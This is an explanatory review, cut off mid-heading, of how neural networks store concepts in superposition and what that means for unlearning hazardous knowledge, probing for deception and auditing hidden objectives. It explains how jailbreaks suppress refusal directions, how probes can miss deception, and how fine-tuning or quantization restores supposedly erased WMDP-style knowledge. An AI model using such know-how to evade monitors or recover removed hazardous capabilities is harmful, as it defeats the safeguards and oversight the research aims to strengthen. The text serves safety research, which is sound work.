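# Distributed concepts in neural networks: consequences for unlearning, monitoring and auditing

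## What does it mean for a concept to have no single home in a network?

In a distributed representation, a neural network holds a concept as a pattern of activity over many units, each of which also helps to represent other concepts. A concept here is anything a model can represent and use, such as a fact, a category, a skill or the intention to mislead. The idea is old, appearing in neuroscience and in early neural network research. It matters to AI safety because developers may want to delete hazardous knowledge, for example about biological weapons, monitor a model for deception while it runs, or audit it for objectives that nobody meant to give it. All three tasks depend on how the model stores concepts, and they would be much easier if each concept had its own unit.

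### The parts of a network

A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers. A language model first turns text into lists of numbers. Each layer then multiplies those numbers by factors called weights, or parameters, adds up the results and passes them on. Training sets the weights through a long series of small corrections, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the input. The numbers that flow through the layers are called activations, and they change with every input. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is a single number.

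Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers consist of several attention heads, each of which moves information from one position in the text to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and work on each position separately. Both kinds read from a running list of numbers and add their results to it. *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers*, an online set of research notes, compares this arrangement to shared memory. For example, the small models in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) have 254 million weights in 16 blocks. Each block has 32 attention heads and 4,096 MLP neurons, and the running list is 1,024 numbers long.

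Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, selected dataset. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and anyone with a copy of the weights can use it to change the model again. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge (the forget set) and keeps the rest (the retain set).

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one concept. It multiplies each activation by a learned factor, adds up the products and classifies the concept as present when the total passes a threshold. Ablation means switching off or deleting a component to see what the model loses. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare interventions such as ablation to knocking out a gene in biology, and explain why probing cannot replace them. If someone throws block letters into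 a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word. Similarly, a successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but researchers need an intervention to show that the model relies on it.

### Local codes and distributed codes

In a local code, each concept has its own unit. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) contrasts this with parallel distributed processing, the view Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart advanced in the 1980s, in which every neuron helps encode many concepts. Bau notes that some neurons in trained networks do respond to one recognisable thing, but many others have no clear meaning. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) concludes more generally that a network does not divide naturally along the lines of its architecture, because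 single neurons and attention heads each respond to several kinds of input and whole layers are too coarse a unit.

Chris Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that the word "distributed" covers two different ideas, composition and superposition. He borrows an example from the neuroscience literature in which neurons that are either on or off represent sixteen objects, made up of four shapes in four colours. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each object, such as "red circle" or "blue square". A compositional code needs only eight, four for colours and four for shapes, and a red circle switches on one of each. Superposition, taken to its extreme, needs only four, because four neurons have sixteen on-off patterns and each pattern can stand for one object. In this last code, no neuron means anything by itself, and a linear probe cannot pick out most of the colours or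 shapes.

Composition and superposition draw on the same limited set of patterns. Ten on-off neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. If concepts can occur in any combination, each combination needs its own pattern. Because n concepts have 2ⁿ combinations, ten neurons can then represent only ten concepts. If no two concepts occur together, each pattern can represent a different concept, so ten neurons can represent about a thousand, although reading them out requires a nonlinear step. People often credit distributed representations with both generalising to new combinations and storing more concepts than there are neurons. Olah attributes the first benefit to composition and the second to superposition, and argues that more of one means less of the other.

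Real concepts mostly fall between these extremes. They are sparse, meaning that any one input involves few of them. Most combinations therefore never occur, and the unused patterns leave room for more concepts.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

In language models, superposition means storing more concepts than a layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of a layer's activations whose size tracks how strongly a concept is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained each network to compress artificial concepts into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them, and examined where each concept was stored.

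The smallest instructive case has two neurons, so that every state of the layer is a point on a plane, and three concepts with these unit vectors:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The three unit vectors, one for each concept, point 120 degrees apart. The network stores an input by adding up the vectors of the concepts that are present. It reads a concept back by taking the dot product of that sum with the concept's vector. The dot product of a unit vector with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the other two is cos 120° = −0.5.

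Suppose only the first concept is present, at full strength. The stored point is w₁, and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are interference. The network then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the output becomes 1, 0, 0, which is correct. If the first two concepts are both present at full strength, the stored point is w₁ + w₂ = (1/2, √3/2) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after ReLU both concepts come out at half strength. If the third is also present at full strength, the vectors cancel and the network recovers none of them.

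Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often concepts occur together. If each of the three occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, two or more occur together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000, and the errors hardly matter. If each occurs in half of the inputs, two or more occur together half of the time. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained showed the same dependence. When concepts were common, a network kept as many as it had dimensions, placed them at right angles and dropped the rest. When concepts were rare, overlapping arrangements appeared. The triangle is the best solution for three equally rare and equally important concepts, and five such concepts in two dimensions formed a pentagon. A purely linear network, without the ReLU, never benefits from storing more concepts than it has dimensions.

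The overlaps can be much smaller in a larger space. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a known lower bound: among ν unit vectors in m dimensions, with ν at least m, some pair must overlap by at least √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))). For three vectors in two dimensions the bound is 0.5, so no arrangement improves on the triangle. As the number of vectors grows, the bound approaches 1/√m, which is about 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions. A language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, the word pieces it reads and writes, in at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in all four families of open models they analysed.

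The evidence is less direct for more abstract concepts. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) points out that overlap is hard to measure without the true list of a model's concepts, which nobody has for a real model. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the tidy geometry would. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true of networks or merely a useful way of describing them.

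### Three senses of "no single home"

In the mildest sense, a concept has no single home if its direction spans many neurons. Olah calls this sense trivial, because rotating the coordinate axes would turn such a code into one that nobody would call distributed. This kind of distribution does not require superposition, since every neuron can help represent every input even when the layer holds no more concepts than it has dimensions.

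A behaviour can involve thousands of neurons and still be simple to describe and manipulate. According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), ablating one direction in a chat model's activations disables its ability to refuse harmful requests, and adding that direction makes it refuse harmless ones. *PERSONA* (2026) computes a vector for each personality trait by subtracting the average activations over responses that suppress the trait from the average over responses that express it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures a trait by projecting layer-20 activations onto such a vector, and tries to alter the trait by adding a multiple of the vector during generation. Sharkey and colleagues take the successes of probing and steering as support for the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that some concepts are directions. The strong form,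 that all concepts are directions, is false for some models.

One concept can also have several directions. Refusal is the best-studied case. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a multi-dimensional cone containing infinitely many directions that control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals over a missing ability or an unclear request. Steering along any of these directions had much the same effect, which the paper attributes to a core that all the kinds share, with further parts specific to each. *Minionese* (2026) reviews a finding by Zhao and colleagues that the harmfulness of a request and the refusal of it have separate directions, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round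 safety training) can suppress the refusal while the signal for harmfulness remains. A single direction can therefore be enough to control a behaviour without capturing everything the network represents about it.

The third possibility is that a model holds a concept in several copies, or reaches it by several routes. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that representations are spread across attention heads and layers. In some models, when researchers ablate one component, others take over its function. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports a behavioural hint of multiple routes. Models more easily recalled facts with many strong connections to other facts, with correlations averaging between 0.39 and 0.51. The paper's interpretation is that these connections act as additional retrieval pathways. The correlations are consistent with that interpretation but do not show the pathways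 themselves.

### Deletion, monitoring and auditing

Unlearning a concept requires removing every usable copy of it, so copies and alternative routes are the main obstacle. Unlearning methods often act at only one place in the network. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) intervenes mainly at layer 7, although it acknowledges that a concept may extend over other layers. When the researchers ablated a direction for truthfulness at layers 15 and 30, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell further than at layer 7. The paper suggests that concepts are more entangled in deeper layers, so removing a concept there does more damage to the model's other abilities.

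Superposition causes such harm. In the triangle, deleting the first concept removes every vector's component along w₁. The other two vectors keep about 87 per cent of their length but now point in exactly opposite directions, so they cancel whenever both concepts occur at equal strength. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) measured the harm in 30 small networks that store 16 features in four dimensions. Two of the features, A and B, are stored in opposite directions. Removing B's direction more than doubled the average error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0457.

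The alternative was to leave the stored representation alone and train only the output stage to stop signalling B. This left A completely intact, but the AUROC of B's output, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.853 to 0.504, where 0.5 is guessing. Restoring a single number, the constant that the network adds to B's output before the ReLU, brought the AUROC back to 0.820, so a model may still hold information that it no longer outputs.

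In language models too, an update aimed at one person or thing also shifts whatever shares its directions, as *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) explains. Wybitul and colleagues tested whether this entanglement causes collateral damage. They trained six models on English Wikipedia, varied how far training separated biology from everything else, and applied three unlearning methods to each model. For the same amount of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on retained text as the most separated models under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third, where the error ranges overlapped. The altered training may also have changed other properties of the models, but this is better evidence than earlier comparisons that varied the unlearning data and methods, because both were the same throughout.

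Connections to other facts can even make a fact easier to remove. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, one unlearning method that pushes a model's weights away from the forget set reversed the correlation between connectedness and recall in all eight combinations of model and subject. The best-connected facts became the least likely to survive, presumably because updates aimed at their neighbours repeatedly changed the weights they shared. A gentler method, which overrides the model's answers, only weakened the correlation. The number of routes to a fact therefore does not by itself predict how hard the fact is to remove.

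Monitoring a concept requires only one reliable signal, so redundant copies do no harm, and a linear probe can read a direction that spans thousands of neurons. It is a more serious problem when one concept has several directions. A probe trained on examples of one kind of lie may learn a direction specific to that kind and miss another. Whether deception splits into several directions as refusal does has to be tested, but the refusal results are a reason for caution. Superposition can also weaken the signal. In the triangle example, the reading for the first concept drops from 1 to 0.5 when the second is also present, so a probe with a threshold of 0.6 would miss it.

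An auditor has to find something that nobody has described in advance, so there are no labelled examples on which to train a probe. This makes a concept hard to find even if it is a single direction spread over many neurons. The auditor could check neurons one at a time if each concept had its own, but a layer has infinitely many directions, and nothing marks the ones that matter. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition also prevents the auditor from finding one concept, subtracting it and searching what is left. The concepts' directions are not all at right angles, so subtracting one removes part of the others.

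Some researchers have proposed a complete list of a model's features as a goal for safety research. The most popular tools for making such a list are sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a model's activations using a few features at a time from a large learned dictionary. Even a complete list would not be enough for an audit. Any model that represents the world well will have features for deception, because people deceive one another, so finding such a feature would not show that the model itself is deceptive. The auditor would have to show that those features play no part in the computations that produce the model's own behavior.

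## Is hazardous knowledge gone after unlearning?

Developers could keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, but retraining a large model on filtered data is expensive. Most unlearning methods therefore fine-tune the finished model. They can lower its score on a test of the unwanted knowledge almost to chance. In many experiments, however, a little further training on text that did not contain the knowledge brought most of it back. Researchers call this relearning.

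### How the main methods work

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Ordinary training lowers the loss −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to the correct text y after the prompt x. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

Gradient ascent reverses this step for text in the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write it as minimising

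L_GA = E_forget[log π(y|x)]

where E_forget is the average over the forget set. This loss has no lower limit. As the probability of the correct text falls from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.01, the loss falls from 0 to −2.3 and then to −4.6, and it can go on falling. The push on the weights does not weaken after the model has lost the text, so the weights keep moving and the model loses its other abilities too. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. In their tests the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish.

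Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds a second term to protect the retain set:

L_GD = −L_forget + α · L_retain

Both L terms on the right are the ordinary training loss, and α sets how strongly the method protects retained knowledge. The two terms conflict wherever the forget set and the retain set depend on the same weights.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forget term so that it stops pushing when the text is gone:

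L_NPO = (2/β) · E_forget[log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)]

Here π_ref is the probability that the original model assigned to the same text, and β is a positive constant. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r = π/π_ref. With β = 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 when the text's probability is a tenth of its original value, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget some of 200 invented authors. Combined with a retain term, it gave the first reasonable results for forgetting half of the data, whereas earlier methods had trouble with a tenth.

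Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations instead of the output probabilities. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, set out its loss, which in simplified notation is

L_RMU = E_forget[Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²] + α · E_retain[Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²]

The vector h(t) contains the activations at one chosen layer for token t, and h₀(t) contains the original model's activations for the same token. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, and c scales it. The first term pulls the activations for every forget-set token towards the same meaningless point, while the second keeps the activations for other text where they were. The random vector must stay the same throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* explains that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so a new vector at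 every step would pull in a new direction each time and leave the activations roughly where they began.

RMU changes only a few layers. The later layers keep their old weights, including any that help recall the facts, but they now receive noise whenever a hazardous topic comes up. This suggests that RMU may block access to knowledge without removing it.

### What a low score on WMDP means

The usual test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The biology part has 1,273 questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). Academics and technical consultants wrote the benchmark at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from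 different organisations checked each question. To make the test safe to publish, Li and colleagues left out the most sensitive information and asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or is one component of it.

*Beyond Forgetting* reports results for a close variant of RMU that adds a random vector to the original activations. The variant lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from 54.4 to 25.6 per cent on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.4 to 55.9 per cent. RMU works less well on some models. Atil and colleagues applied it to four models of similar size and combined forgetting and retained knowledge in a single score from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.28 to 0.40 on one model and by no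 more than 0.01 on the other three.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The inference from a low score is reasonable for a model that never learned the material, but much weaker for one trained to do badly on it. An accuracy near 25 per cent shows that the model does not reliably pick the right option when asked in this format. The model might still answer in another language, in free text, or when the fact is only one step in a longer question. The score also does not directly measure what the weights store.

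Li and colleagues report that neither linear probes nor adversarial attacks recovered the knowledge that their method, RMU, had removed. But probes use the model's activations, which RMU deliberately scrambles, so they can fail even if the knowledge is still there. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes also fail on RMU models that people have jailbroken by hand.

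### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger give removal an exact meaning. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it dated from 1949 instead, and that developers had trained a model on that fact and then unlearned it in the same way. If unlearning really removes the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights which of the two years had been the right answer. In the terms of information theory, the weights and the answer share no information:

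I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the answer.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on some of them and test it on the rest. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some of them does not help in guessing the others. If accuracy on the remaining facts rises, the information must still have been in the weights, because the retraining cannot have taught it.

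They ran the test mainly on the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model, using four collections of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, non-overlapping WMDP questions, MMLU questions, and invented birthdays. They removed the facts with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and kept only the settings that lowered the model's accuracy on retained questions by at most 5 per cent. They then retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They used ordinary prose for unlearning and multiple choice for retraining and testing, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

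The recovery rate is the accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. For everything the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88 per cent with all three methods. The rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 60 per cent, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 42 per cent by guessing, but 88 per cent is far above what guessing could explain. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical dates so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25 per cent, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

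The birthdays served as a check on the method because one random birthday can't be worked out from another. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2 per cent after retraining on some of them. Deeb and Roger then taught the birthdays to a model by fine-tuning and unlearned them again. The recovery rate was now below 35 per cent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it remained high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. They tested only one such dataset, but the result is a reason to be careful with benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them.

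In another check, Deeb and Roger made sure that the knowledge was still there. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on these birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, but retraining on some of them quickly raised it to 83 per cent on the rest. A high recovery rate is therefore good evidence that knowledge remained. However, if each fact is hidden in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others, so a low recovery rate does not establish that the knowledge is gone.

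### What kind of text brings knowledge back

Deeb and Roger retrained on facts from the same collection as the ones they tested. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained on text less closely related to the test questions. They used three unlearning methods to try to remove WMDP knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on harmless public text about related general topics, which they had checked did not directly answer any of the test questions. Another AI model scored written answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent reduced the score to 1.67, gradient difference to 1.09 and NPO to 1. After fine-tuning, the three scores were 5.2, 5.2 and 5.08. The scores measure the quality of the text rather than its usefulness to someone with bad intentions, but they show that the models could again produce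 what unlearning had seemed to remove.

Hu and colleagues easily recovered knowledge targeted by RMU when they asked multiple-choice questions, but they could not get the model to complete sentences correctly. The format of the test can therefore affect whether unlearning seems to have worked.

In a smaller experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise long lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept recurring. They unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair, then retrained it on passages that stopped at "Anthony". These passages did not contain "Mark", yet the model became more likely to write it after "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in each list, it came back in every test after 17 steps of retraining. It came back in 97 per cent of tests when it had occurred five times, in 23 per cent when it had occurred three times, and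 in none when it had occurred once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not removed the link between them, so training on one name restored the other.

These results suggest that knowledge comes back because the retraining text is on a related topic. A later benchmark, BLUR, supported this view by grouping retraining texts by their relevance to the forgotten material and finding the most recovery with the most relevant texts. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They noticed that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others, and that recovery often peaked partway through training and then declined. When they gave every model the same number of steps and compared the highest recovery each one reached, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In a test about Harry Potter, the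 filler text "Lorem ipsum" brought back about as much knowledge as passages about the books.

Yoon and colleagues propose that retraining data with similar wording does more to recover forgotten knowledge than data on a similar topic. They tested this on TOFU, where a model had to forget the full names of invented authors. One retraining set contained other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same words as the forgotten questions. They measured the similarity of two texts by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The set with similar wording scored 0.45 and the set about the same authors scored 0.23. After the model had unlearned the names through 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on facts about the same authors never brought them back, while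 a few steps on the similarly worded questions did. NPO and a third method showed the same pattern.

Yoon and colleagues argue that forgotten knowledge can return after retraining because unlearning often suppresses the wrong part of an answer. The answers in TOFU repeat a formula such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. When they measured the model's loss on the two parts separately, they found that unlearning had raised it more on the formula than on the name. Retraining on other authors' names restored the formula, and the forgotten name followed. When they reworded the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, the losses on the formula and the name rose about equally. After 50 steps of this unlearning, retraining no longer brought the names back, and the model also kept more of its other knowledge.

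This comparison is convincing for TOFU, but TOFU may be an especially favourable case. Its questions are unusually uniform, and the models learn its facts through fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found to behave differently from original training. The evidence from BLUR is weaker because its retraining sets hardly differ in how closely their wording matches the questions. For the Harry Potter questions, similarity ranges only from 0.18 to 0.19. The two explanations are also compatible. In the experiment with names, English text that ended in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while a list of other English names restored it in 20 per cent of tests and gibberish in 9 per cent. In both studies, knowledge returned most readily when the retraining repaired something that the forgotten text also relied on.

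### Why knowledge returns

Nobody can read the weights of a language model well enough to see this repair happen. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies much smaller networks. Each has two layers and learns a logical rule. For example, a network may receive 16 on-off inputs in four groups of four and learn to answer yes if all the inputs in at least one group are on. Each group, called a clause, represents a concept. Some neurons detect clauses, and others cancel false alarms. Researchers can read such a network directly because a neuron that detects a clause has large positive weights on that clause's inputs.

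Kodama and colleagues compared three methods of erasing one clause, or sometimes two, until the network no longer detected it at all but still detected the others. Gradient ascent works as it does in a language model. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to detect the unwanted clause better, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the original on data that leaves out the unwanted clause.

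They then retrained each network for up to 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and recorded when it again detected the erased clause in 80 per cent of cases. The table gives the median number of epochs for rules whose clauses share no inputs. The last column gives the cosine distance between the original weights and the weights after erasure. This distance is 0 when the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

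| Method of erasure | Retraining on the erased clause | Retraining only on other clauses | Distance from the original weights (detecting neurons / cancelling neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 37 epochs; 54% of runs did not recover | 0.000 / 0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 epochs | 14 epochs; 17% of runs did not recover | 0.004 / 0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | no run recovered | 1.013 / 0.989 |

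Gradient ascent stopped the network from detecting the clause but left the pattern of its weights almost unchanged. Retraining on other clauses then brought the erased clause back in nearly half of the runs, although the training data did not contain it. Recovery was more common when the clauses shared some inputs. In that case, only 17 per cent of the runs failed to recover the clause after gradient ascent, and the median recovery time fell to 25 epochs.

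After distillation, retraining on the erased clause alone taught it to the new network, as it would any network, but took about twice as long as after gradient ascent. Retraining on all the clauses, including the erased one, did not teach it within 60 epochs. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new network had organised itself around the remaining clauses and had little room for another. The large distance in the table is weaker evidence, because different random starting weights alone could produce it. These results don't show whether distillation is as durable in a large language model.

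If unlearning changes a model's weights only slightly, knowledge may return without any training when the model is quantized. Developers often quantize models, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory. Kodama and colleagues cite a paper by Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, among the evidence that unlearning methods are fragile. Suppose that unlearning changes a weight from 0.53 to 0.48 and that quantization rounds weights to the nearest tenth. Both values become 0.5, which erases the change. A change from 0.56 to 0.54 would survive, because those values round to 0.6 and 0.5, but the smaller the change, the more often rounding will erase it. A method that changes the weights as little as possible to protect other knowledge is therefore more vulnerable to this problem.

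Rounding does not explain why training on other clauses restores the erased one. Kodama and colleagues consider two explanations. The erasure may be so slight that almost any change to the weights undoes it. Or the erased clause may share weights with other clauses, so that strengthening those clauses moves the shared weights back towards their original values.

An example with two weights shows how the second process works. Suppose both weights start at 1. The model recalls fact A if w₁ + w₂ is at least 1.5 and fact B if w₁ is at least 0.5, so at first it recalls both. Unlearning lowers both weights to 0.6. The sum is now 1.2, which is too low for A, but w₁ is still high enough for B, so a test would show that the model had forgotten A and kept B. Retraining on B alone until B is as strong as before raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0.6, because B does not use w₂. The sum is now 1.6, so the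 model recalls A again, although A never appeared in the retraining data. The distance measure in the table would not have revealed that anything was missing after unlearning, because (0.6, 0.6) points in the same direction as (1, 1) and their cosine distance is zero.

To tell the two processes apart, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes in the weights: the change that would exactly undo the erasure, and the change that retraining actually made. They calculated how much of the second lies along the same line as the first:

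parallel fraction = (length of the part along that line) / (total length of the change)

In the two-weight example, undoing the erasure would take a change of (0.4, 0.4) and retraining makes a change of (0.4, 0), so the parallel fraction is 0.71. Kodama and colleagues calculated this fraction separately for each neuron and clause, using one weight per input. In the networks erased by the task-vector method, the average fraction was between 0.91 and 1.00 for every type of neuron, clause and retraining data. After gradient ascent, it ranged more widely, from 0.71 to 1.00. A random change would give an average of about 0.42 for a clause with four inputs and 0.29 for one with eight. The measured values are much higher, so random drift is unlikely to explain them.

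However, the fraction does not show which way the weights moved. A length is never negative, so a network that moved further from its original weights along the same line would also score 1. In the example, a change from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.2) has a parallel fraction of 1, even though it weakens fact A. The weights probably moved back in the runs where the network detected the clause again. But after gradient ascent, more than half of the runs with retraining on other clauses did not recover, while the average fraction for the erased clause was still 0.98 or 0.99. The weights in those runs may have moved back too little or moved the wrong way. A signed measure would distinguish the two. The results support the idea that retraining reverses the erasure, but they come from very small networks with sharply defined concepts, and Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

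### Unlearning only what is specific to a fact

The two-weight example also suggests a better way to unlearn. Suppose unlearning had left w₁ at 1 and lowered w₂ to 0.4. Fact A would score 1.4 and fail, but B would keep its full strength. Retraining on B would then leave the weights unchanged, so A would stay forgotten.

Sondej and Yang (2025) propose a version of this for language models in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They argue that knowledge comes back because unlearning targets the wrong representations. Training a model to make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" can remove the fact, but it can also damage the model's representation of what a capital is, or of the role of the word "is". They found that the update for unlearning this sentence also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84 per cent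 as strongly. The two sentences share most of their activations, so most of the damage falls on general concepts. Other texts use those concepts too, and retraining on almost any of them can repair the damage.

To test this idea, Sondej and Yang ran 50 unlearning experiments and retrained the model after each one. Retraining could usually reverse forgetting that occurred after the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 per cent, but not forgetting that occurred before then. This would explain why Deeb and Roger, who allowed retained accuracy to fall by up to 5 per cent, saw so much knowledge return. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1 per cent threshold by trial and error, so it may differ for other models and data.

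Their method removes the general part of each update before applying it. The update to a layer's weights is a product of two vectors, the activations that enter the layer and the gradients that come back from its output. CIR collects both vectors over the forget set and finds the directions in which they vary most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. It treats these directions, together with the average vector, as general knowledge and subtracts them:

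a′ = a − (a · m)m

a_pure = a′ − Σ (a′ · pᵢ)pᵢ

Here a is an activation vector, m is the average vector scaled to length 1, and the vectors pᵢ are the main directions of variation. Sondej and Yang removed 24 such directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients. They also tried the simpler method of switching off individual elements of the vectors, but this still harmed other knowledge because of superposition.

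They tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. Following Deeb and Roger's design, they retrained the model on 80 per cent of the facts and tested it on the other 20 per cent. The baselines were gradient difference and Circuit Breakers, a method that pushes activations away from their original directions. CIR reduced post-retraining accuracy 80 times as much as the better baseline did in biology, and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. It took less than three seconds per fact on one GPU.

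These ratios need to be read with care, because a ratio can be very large when the figure it divides by is very small. For example, a reduction of 24 percentage points is 80 times a reduction of 0.3 points. Sondej and Yang also report that CIR does 30 times less damage to general performance, but that number comes from their own stopping rules, which stopped CIR when the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1 per cent and the baselines when it had risen by 3 per cent. The looser limit was reasonable, because the baselines lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point under the stricter one. The comparison does not include NPO or RMU. All of the figures come from the method's developers and from a single model, so results from other groups and on other models would be important further evidence.

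*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), by another group, criticises RMU and related methods for disturbing activations regardless of which features this affects. It calls for more selective changes where hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap. The paper agrees with Sondej and Yang about the problem but does not test their solution.

Some of the accuracy that models regain when retrained after CIR may not come from recovered knowledge. Sondej and Yang suspect that models can guess certain WMDP answers from their form. In cybersecurity, the correct option was the longest in 52 per cent of the questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14 per cent of the others. Retraining on multiple-choice questions may train a model to choose long answers, which would inflate recovery rates for any unlearning method tested the same way.

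A more basic difficulty is that a model can reach one fact by several routes. With a smaller model, Sondej and Yang measured how far an ordinary unlearning update for "The capital of France is Paris" affects the same sentence in other languages. The effect was about half as strong in German and Spanish, but only 16 per cent as strong in Russian and 4 per cent in Portuguese. Removing the fact completely would mean unlearning it in those languages too. When they trained the model only to stop producing the correct answer, it could still recognise that answer among several options, so they chose an unlearning loss that acts on internal activations.

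The number of facts is another obstacle. The experiments removed a few hundred, and Sondej and Yang estimate that real protection would require removing orders of magnitude more. Experts would have to write much of the training material, and publishing it would be dangerous. CIR is also unsuited to removing tendencies such as deceptiveness or power-seeking. It relies on the assumption that whatever is common in the text is harmless, which is reasonable when the target is a rare fact about a virus. But deception and the pursuit of power are common in the texts that models learn from, so CIR would probably leave them in place as general knowledge.

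## Can the place where a model stores a concept be found and cut out?

Most unlearning methods train a model towards a different output, and the gradients determine which weights change. A more direct approach is to find and delete the components that store a concept. If no other copy existed, later training would have nothing to restore. Researchers have tried this with neurons, attention heads, directions and individual weights.

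### Cutting out neurons

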